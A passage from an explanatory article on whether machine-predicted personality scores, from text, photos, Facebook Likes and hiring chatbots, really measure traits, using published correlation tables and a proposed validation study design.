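| Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 | 0.62 |

GPT-4's answers were the same in both of its rows, and only the labels changed. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster. Llama also agreed with GPT-4 more than with people, so labels from one model can raise another model's score. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related bias, in which models acting as judges favour other models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model.

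Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more than these paid online workers did. But suggestions could easily sway personality ratings too, because annotators have little evidence to judge from. If each annotator sees GPT-4's extraversion score before giving their own, GPT-4 will appear to judge extraversion well. The annotators will also agree more with each other, which will make the labels look more reliable by the usual check. Adding annotators won't help if they all see the same suggestion.

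## Testing whether a predicted score measures the trait

A program can agree with annotators, with a second language model and with its own earlier runs simply because they all used the same text. Testing whether its scores measure the trait requires evidence from another source, which researchers rarely collect. Most of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed tested only how well predictions matched the labels. One paper came close to testing discriminant validity, which is how distinct a measure of one trait is from measures of other traits. One other paper tested both stability over time and links to outside measures the way psychologists test a questionnaire.

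Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, argue that a prediction program should go through the same checks as any new personality scale. These are checks that shared material cannot pass by itself:

| Compare the score with | If it measures the trait | If it measures only an impression of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw other material | Agreement drops but stays well above zero | Agreement almost disappears |
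| Scores from a new setting | People keep roughly the same order | The order changes with the kind of text or clip |
| Measures of other traits | It agrees best with its own trait | It agrees about equally with several traits |
| Scores from material produced months later | People keep roughly the same order | The order changes, unless the impression is a lasting one |
| Later behaviour | It predicts what people do | It predicts mainly how others react to the material |

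Some impressions of a person last, and some stay the same across settings, so a program that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

### Reading a table of traits by methods

To check whether a score is distinct from other traits, psychologists measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice*, published the figures for such a table. They had questionnaire scores for 254 Twitter users with at least 50 tweets each, and estimated the same traits from the tweets with a model trained on about 70,000 Facebook users. These are the correlations for two of the traits, with the effects of age and gender removed:

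| | Conscientiousness, self-report | Agreeableness, self-report | Conscientiousness, tweets | Agreeableness, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, self-report | | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness, self-report | 0.26 | | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness, tweets | 0.22 | 0.12 | | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness, tweets | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.35 | |

The correlation between two measures of the same trait is 0.22 for conscientiousness and 0.15 for agreeableness. These should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.02 and 0.12. The gap is clear for conscientiousness but tiny for agreeableness, and with 254 people each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12.

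The same-trait correlations do not meet the harder requirement of also exceeding 0.35, the correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness as estimated from tweets. Predicted conscientiousness therefore correlates more strongly with predicted agreeableness than with self-reported conscientiousness. Some of the 0.35 is real overlap between the traits, since the two self-reports also correlate at 0.26.

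If the program had picked up only a general impression that someone is nice, its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores would correlate at nearly 1, and its conscientiousness score would match self-reported agreeableness about as well as self-reported conscientiousness. The real program did better. Across all five traits, the correlation between tweet-based and questionnaire scores averaged 0.19 for the same trait and, ignoring the sign, 0.07 for different traits. So the scores carry some information about particular traits, but not much. For two questionnaires in Soto and John's student data, the corresponding averages were about 0.77 and 0.21.

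A chatbot built for hiring did worse on two traits. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) had 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro fill in a 50-item questionnaire and then answer at least 15 open questions from a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Each question targeted one narrow part of a trait, such as trust or organisation.

| Chatbot score | O, questionnaire | C, questionnaire | E, questionnaire | A, questionnaire | N, questionnaire |
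|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| Neuroticism | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The chatbot's agreeableness score matched self-reported extraversion better than self-reported agreeableness, and its neuroticism score matched none of the self-reported traits. Reversing its extraversion score would have given a better estimate of neuroticism. Yet the chatbot's three neuroticism ratings agreed with each other better than its ratings for any other trait, with an internal consistency of 0.85. A developer who checked only internal consistency would have concluded that neuroticism was the chatbot's best scale.

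### Why predicted traits overlap

In several studies, predicted traits correlated more strongly with each other than self-reported traits did. Bleidorn and Hopwood report this for the Facebook language model by Park and others. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, found the same when they predicted self-reports from photographs of faces. They collected photos from 12,447 volunteers and set aside 1,245 of the volunteers for testing. The table gives the average correlation between different traits, ignoring the sign.

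| Material | Self-reported traits | Self-reported traits, corrected for random error | Predicted traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts (Park and others) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Tweets (Liu and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Photos of men (Kachur and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Photos of women (Kachur and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The middle column corrects for random error in the questionnaire answers, which makes self-reported traits look more distinct than they are. The correction assumes a reliability of 0.80 for every scale. It removes the extra overlap for the tweets and for the men's photos, and halves it for the Facebook posts. The averages are therefore weaker evidence against the programs than they first appear.

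Correlations between individual pairs of traits are more revealing. Among women, conscientiousness and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.51 when self-reported and −0.77 when predicted. Agreeableness and openness were positively correlated in self-reports (0.20 for men and 0.23 for women) but negatively correlated in the predictions (−0.32 and −0.24). Random error alone wouldn't reverse a correlation in samples this large, so the predicted traits must differ in content from the self-reported ones.

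Predicted scores for different traits can overlap when they rely on the same cue. Bleidorn and Hopwood mention that a Facebook Like for the brand Hello Kitty predicted high openness and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. In an extreme case, complaining might be the only useful cue in a set of posts. A program trained on self-reports would correctly learn that people who complain are, on average, more neurotic and less agreeable. But its scores for the two traits would correlate at −1, so it could never identify someone who is both anxious and kind. Novikov and colleagues describe a study of software developers by Calefato and others that found a less extreme overlap. Two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in the five predicted traits, whereas they would account for 40% if the traits were unrelated.

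Kachur and colleagues suggest that the overlap in their predictions might come from a biological factor behind all five traits or from differences in picture quality. Picture quality is the more likely reason that the predictions overlap more than the self-reports do, since a biological factor should have affected the self-reports too. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* similarly criticises concluding from accurate predictions that facial structure and personality share a cause. The volunteers chose their own photos, and lighting, hairstyle and head angle may have improved the predictions.

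### Raters who saw other material

In the cover letter example, the program agreed at 0.665 with annotators who had read the same letters. Suppose equally accurate annotators talk to the applicants by phone and never see the letters. The polish of a letter can't affect their ratings, so the expected agreement is only the part due to the trait, 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. For friends whose ratings correlate with the trait at 0.70, it is 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.25. A program that measured only polish would still agree with the letter readers at 0.53, but its expected agreement with the phone annotators and the friends would be zero. An agreement of 0.25 with friends can therefore be better evidence that the program measures the trait than an agreement of 0.665 with annotators who read the same letters.

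Park and others compared their predictions with informant reports, and Bleidorn and Hopwood write that the two correlated significantly. But the informants in the myPersonality project took part through a Facebook app, and a user's Facebook friends have probably read many of the posts that the program scored. Informants who hadn't seen those posts, such as former flatmates who never use Facebook, would have made a stricter test.

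Raters who see separate material can still share an impression if the person makes the same impression in both settings. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* describes an experiment by Weisbuch and others in which people talked to a partner for five minutes. The partners they liked more also had Facebook pages that other people liked more. Raters in both settings may therefore score a likeable person high on agreeableness, whether or not the person is agreeable.

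### A new setting

When Liu and colleagues applied the Facebook model to tweets, its correlations with self-reports fell from above 0.3 to between 0.15 and 0.22. Both sets of labels were questionnaire scores, so the drop must come from the change of platform and people. The model still ranked people better than chance on all five traits, which a score based only on Facebook users' habits would not have done.

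In *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text*, Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues (2019) had 18 psychology students rate the Big Five traits in short Swedish texts, nearly all from forums and comment sections, on a scale from −3 to 3. Their best model reached an average R² of 0.49 in cross-validation, and 0.75 for agreeableness. They then tested it on different kinds of text, 186 cover letters and 68 self-descriptions, and compared its predictions with the writers' questionnaire scores instead of student ratings. R² was negative for every trait in both sets.

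| | Annotators' ratings | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and comments | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Cover letters | Not tested | −1.34 |
| Self-descriptions | Not tested | −2.44 |

The type of text could explain the failure. Two of the four websites were hostile to immigration, one of them run by a national socialist movement, and a third was a forum for parents. Texts from the two hostile sites more often got ratings below zero, and those from the parents' forum more often got ratings above zero. A model can do well on such texts by recognising angry comments, but that cue would not help with cover letters, which rarely express anger.

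The type of label could explain the model's failure on the cover letters just as well as the type of text. The students rated the impression that a few sentences gave, while the letter writers answered questionnaires about their lives. The model might have failed to match self-reports even for the forum posts. To separate the two explanations, Akrami and colleagues would have needed the same students' ratings of the cover letters, or questionnaires from the forum users. The type of label would explain the failure if the model matched the students' ratings of the cover letters, and the type of text would explain it if the model did not.

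A change of scale also contributed. The average absolute error was actually slightly smaller on the cover letters (0.80) than on the forum texts (0.84). But the self-reports varied much less than the students' ratings, partly because the researchers had chosen forum texts with extreme ratings, and R² judges errors against the variation in the labels. If predictions have the right average but are k times as spread out as the labels, then

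R² = 2rk − k²

With r = 0.3 and k = 1.5, R² is −1.35, almost exactly the result for the cover letters. The model might therefore have ranked the applicants as well as many published programs do.

A recent test with a new topic had better results. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity*, scored the personality of 133 people from chats about what kinds of work interested them. The scores agreed with self-reports and distinguished between traits about as well as scores from chats designed to assess personality. This suggests that the programs don't need such targeted questions. But the chats still had a lot in common with the self-reports, since someone who tells a chatbot that they would love to paint for a living has practically answered a questionnaire item about openness.

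### Stability over time

A valid score should change little in a few months, because people's rankings on self-reported traits stay fairly constant over several years, with a correlation of about 0.6 or more in research cited by Novikov and colleagues. Park's language-based scores were also fairly stable over six months. Marengo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between a model's scores from one year's posts and its scores from the next year's.

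This test removes impressions that depend on one bad day or one blurry video, but not those that depend on a person's face. In the study by Kachur and colleagues, 79% to 88% of the variation in predicted scores was between people, and the rest was between photos of the same person. Those scores are highly consistent, but a program that judged conscientiousness only by the shape of the jaw would also give consistent scores.

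### Did the scores predict anything else?

The most persuasive test is whether the score predicts outcomes measured independently of both the material the program scored and the person's self-description. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used Facebook Likes and questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers. Their predictions matched self-reports better than friends' ratings did (correlations of 0.56 and 0.49). The predictions also correlated more strongly than friends' ratings with outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and for some outcomes they correlated more strongly than the self-reports.

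Likes can reveal some of these outcomes directly, though. A user who likes a politician's page has revealed a political attitude, and a user who likes a page about cannabis may have revealed substance use. A program trained to predict openness will give such Likes some weight if they are more common among open people. Its openness score can then predict votes better than a questionnaire does without being a better measure of openness. Physical health is a more convincing test because fewer Likes reveal it.

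Novikov and colleagues describe a study by Kern and others in which traits predicted from tweets could distinguish ten occupations with an accuracy above 0.7. Since programmers tweet about programming, the trait scores may partly have measured the topics people tweeted about.

Wright and colleagues found that language models' trait scores predicted daily behaviours and mental health. Participants in one of their samples kept daily video diaries and filled in a daily survey on the same phone app. Someone who describes a quarrel in the video will probably report it in the survey too, so an outcome from those surveys would depend on both what was said in the video and the person's own account.

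*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a follow-up study of 108 people from the diary sample, uses a better outcome, although it concerns symptoms and not the Big Five. Trainee psychologists interviewed the participants before the diaries began, so the diaries couldn't have influenced the interviewers. Every kind of problem that the models scored, such as detachment or lack of restraint, was related to problems found in the interviews. However, the interviewers relied on what participants told them, so the outcome still depended on self-description, and it measured the past. The models' scores also agreed best with self-reports of the same kind of problem, at 0.42 on average.

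In the hiring study, Dukanovic and Krpan used education and job level as outcomes. None of the chatbot's scores predicted either one, and adding all five to the questionnaire scores did not improve the prediction of job level (χ² = 1.03 with 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.96). Self-reported conscientiousness predicted education, but the questionnaire scores did not predict job level.

The study's title claims lower predictive validity for the chatbot, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one outcome and 159 people. Dukanovic and Krpan didn't test whether the questionnaire predicted education significantly better than the chatbot did. Participants had also finished their education before the study, so it didn't test prediction of a later outcome. Participants reported these outcomes themselves in a survey before the chat, but the outcomes are still good in one respect, because most people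 report a degree correctly, whatever they think of their own character.

### What an imperfect substitute can do

Suppose a researcher can't measure a trait T and uses a predicted score P instead, and the two correlate at r. With everything standardised, the difference between their correlations with an outcome Y is the average of (T − P) × Y. The standard deviation of T − P is √(2(1 − r)) and that of Y is 1. An average product can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so

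largest possible difference = √(2(1 − r))

If a trait T and its predicted score P correlate at r, their correlations with an outcome can differ by at most √(2(1 − r)), which is 0.32 for r = 0.95 and 1 for r = 0.5. When r = 0.5, an outcome can correlate at +0.5 with the trait and at −0.5 with the predicted score. This happens if T and P are standardised and the outcome increases linearly with T − P and depends on nothing else. For example, a careers office might offer writing lessons to applicants who are well organised but send sloppy letters. The chance of an offer would then rise with an applicant's conscientiousness and fall with the conscientiousness that a program predicts from the letter.

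Novikov and colleagues simulated such cases and point out that they arise only when the gap between trait and score reflects a real characteristic of people, such as sloppy writing, and the outcome is closely related to that characteristic. If the gap is only random error, P's correlation with the outcome is r times that of T. With an r of 0.50, an outcome that correlates at 0.30 with T would correlate at 0.15 with P. A researcher would need about 350 people instead of 85 for a good chance of detecting the correlation, but its direction would still be right on average.

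Real data fall between these extremes. According to Novikov and colleagues, Carlson and Herdman (2012) collected published correlations for pairs of measures and their outcomes. When the two measures correlated at 0.3, their correlations with the outcome differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of cases, far below the worst case of 1.18. In the other 55%, they differed by 0.1 or more, which is a lot when the correlations themselves are small. For example, the corrected correlation between extraversion and sales performance is 0.22 in a meta-analysis that Dukanovic and Krpan cite. Carlson and Herdman recommend avoiding substitutes that correlate below 0.5 with the original measure, and most personality programs are below that threshold.

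*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (2020) treats a close match between users' self-reported and predicted personality as a sign that they present themselves authentically online, and finds that such users report greater well-being. If the gap between self-reports and predictions is related to well-being, a researcher who replaces questionnaires with predictions could reach different conclusions about which traits are associated with well-being.

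### Could the score be better than the self-report?

Developers can argue that when a prediction and a self-report disagree, the self-report is sometimes the one that's wrong. People misjudge and flatter themselves, and a record of their past behavior might predict their future behavior better than their own answers do. Youyou and colleagues' results for some outcomes support this. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, went further and derived new traits directly from language instead of predicting questionnaire scores.

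Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 candidates for bank jobs with 33 professionals who weren't applying for jobs. On the questionnaire, the candidates scored about half a point higher on most of the desirable traits, on a five-point scale. The chatbot's scores showed no significant difference between the groups, and Dukanovic and Krpan conclude that these scores are resistant to flattering answers. But with 33 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A neuroticism score that is unrelated to people's neuroticism could also show no difference, because it would be unrelated to their attempts to hide it.

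*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* provides some evidence that scores can add to self-reports. A chatbot interviewed 130 students and 88 working adults, and scores from the interviews improved the prediction of helpful behaviour at work beyond what the self-reports predicted. But participants rated their own helpfulness just after describing in the interview how they behave at work. The paper also reports that the interview scores depended more on the method than on the particular trait, so they may well predict something useful other than the trait they are named after.

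To show that a score beats self-reports, a developer would need an outcome, such as attendance, that was recorded later by someone who hadn't seen the material or the scores. The developer should compare both measures on the same people and check whether vocabulary, topic, age or sex explains the advantage. Finally, the score for the relevant trait should predict the outcome better than the scores for other traits do. If predicted openness forecasts punctuality as well as predicted conscientiousness does, the program may still be useful to an employer, but not as a measure of conscientiousness.

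### A study that separates the trait from the impression

A convincing study would start with about 500 people who played no part in training the program. Each person writes a text about an everyday problem and, two months later, records a phone conversation on another subject. One group of annotators sees only the texts and another hears only the conversations. Each person also fills in a long questionnaire, as do two informants from separate parts of that person's life who have not seen the text or heard the conversation. Six months later, the researchers record behaviour chosen in advance for each trait. For conscientiousness, they could lend everyone a recorder like the one in Mairesse and colleagues' study and note who returns it on time. For extraversion, they could use the same recorder to measure how much people talk.

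Two invented programs score conscientiousness from the texts. The first program's scores correlate at 0.65 with the trait and at 0.30 with an impression the text gives that is unrelated to the trait. The second program's scores correlate at 0.10 with the trait and at 0.85 with the impression. As before, the annotators' ratings correlate at 0.40 with the trait and at 0.70 with the impression. The trait correlates at 0.70 with the informants' average rating, at 0.75 with the self-report and at 0.30 with the later behaviour.

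| Correlation of the program's text score with | Mostly trait | Mostly impression |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who read the text | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Annotators who heard the conversation | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Informants | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Self-report | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| The program's own score for the conversation | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Returning the device on time | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The second program does better than the first on the test that most papers on apparent personality report, but worse on all the others. With 500 people, each correlation has a margin of error of at most 0.09, so the study is large enough to detect the difference between the two programs in every row.

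These figures assume that the impression given by the text does not carry over to the conversation. An accent or a well-known stereotype could affect both, so the researchers should also compare scores within each sex and age group. A small experiment would test the effect of polish directly. The researchers have a language model tidy up a random half of the texts without changing their content. Tidying doesn't change how conscientious the writers are, so if the tidied texts get higher conscientiousness scores on average, the difference is due to polish alone. Giving the same texts to annotators would show whether they make the same mistake, and how large it is.
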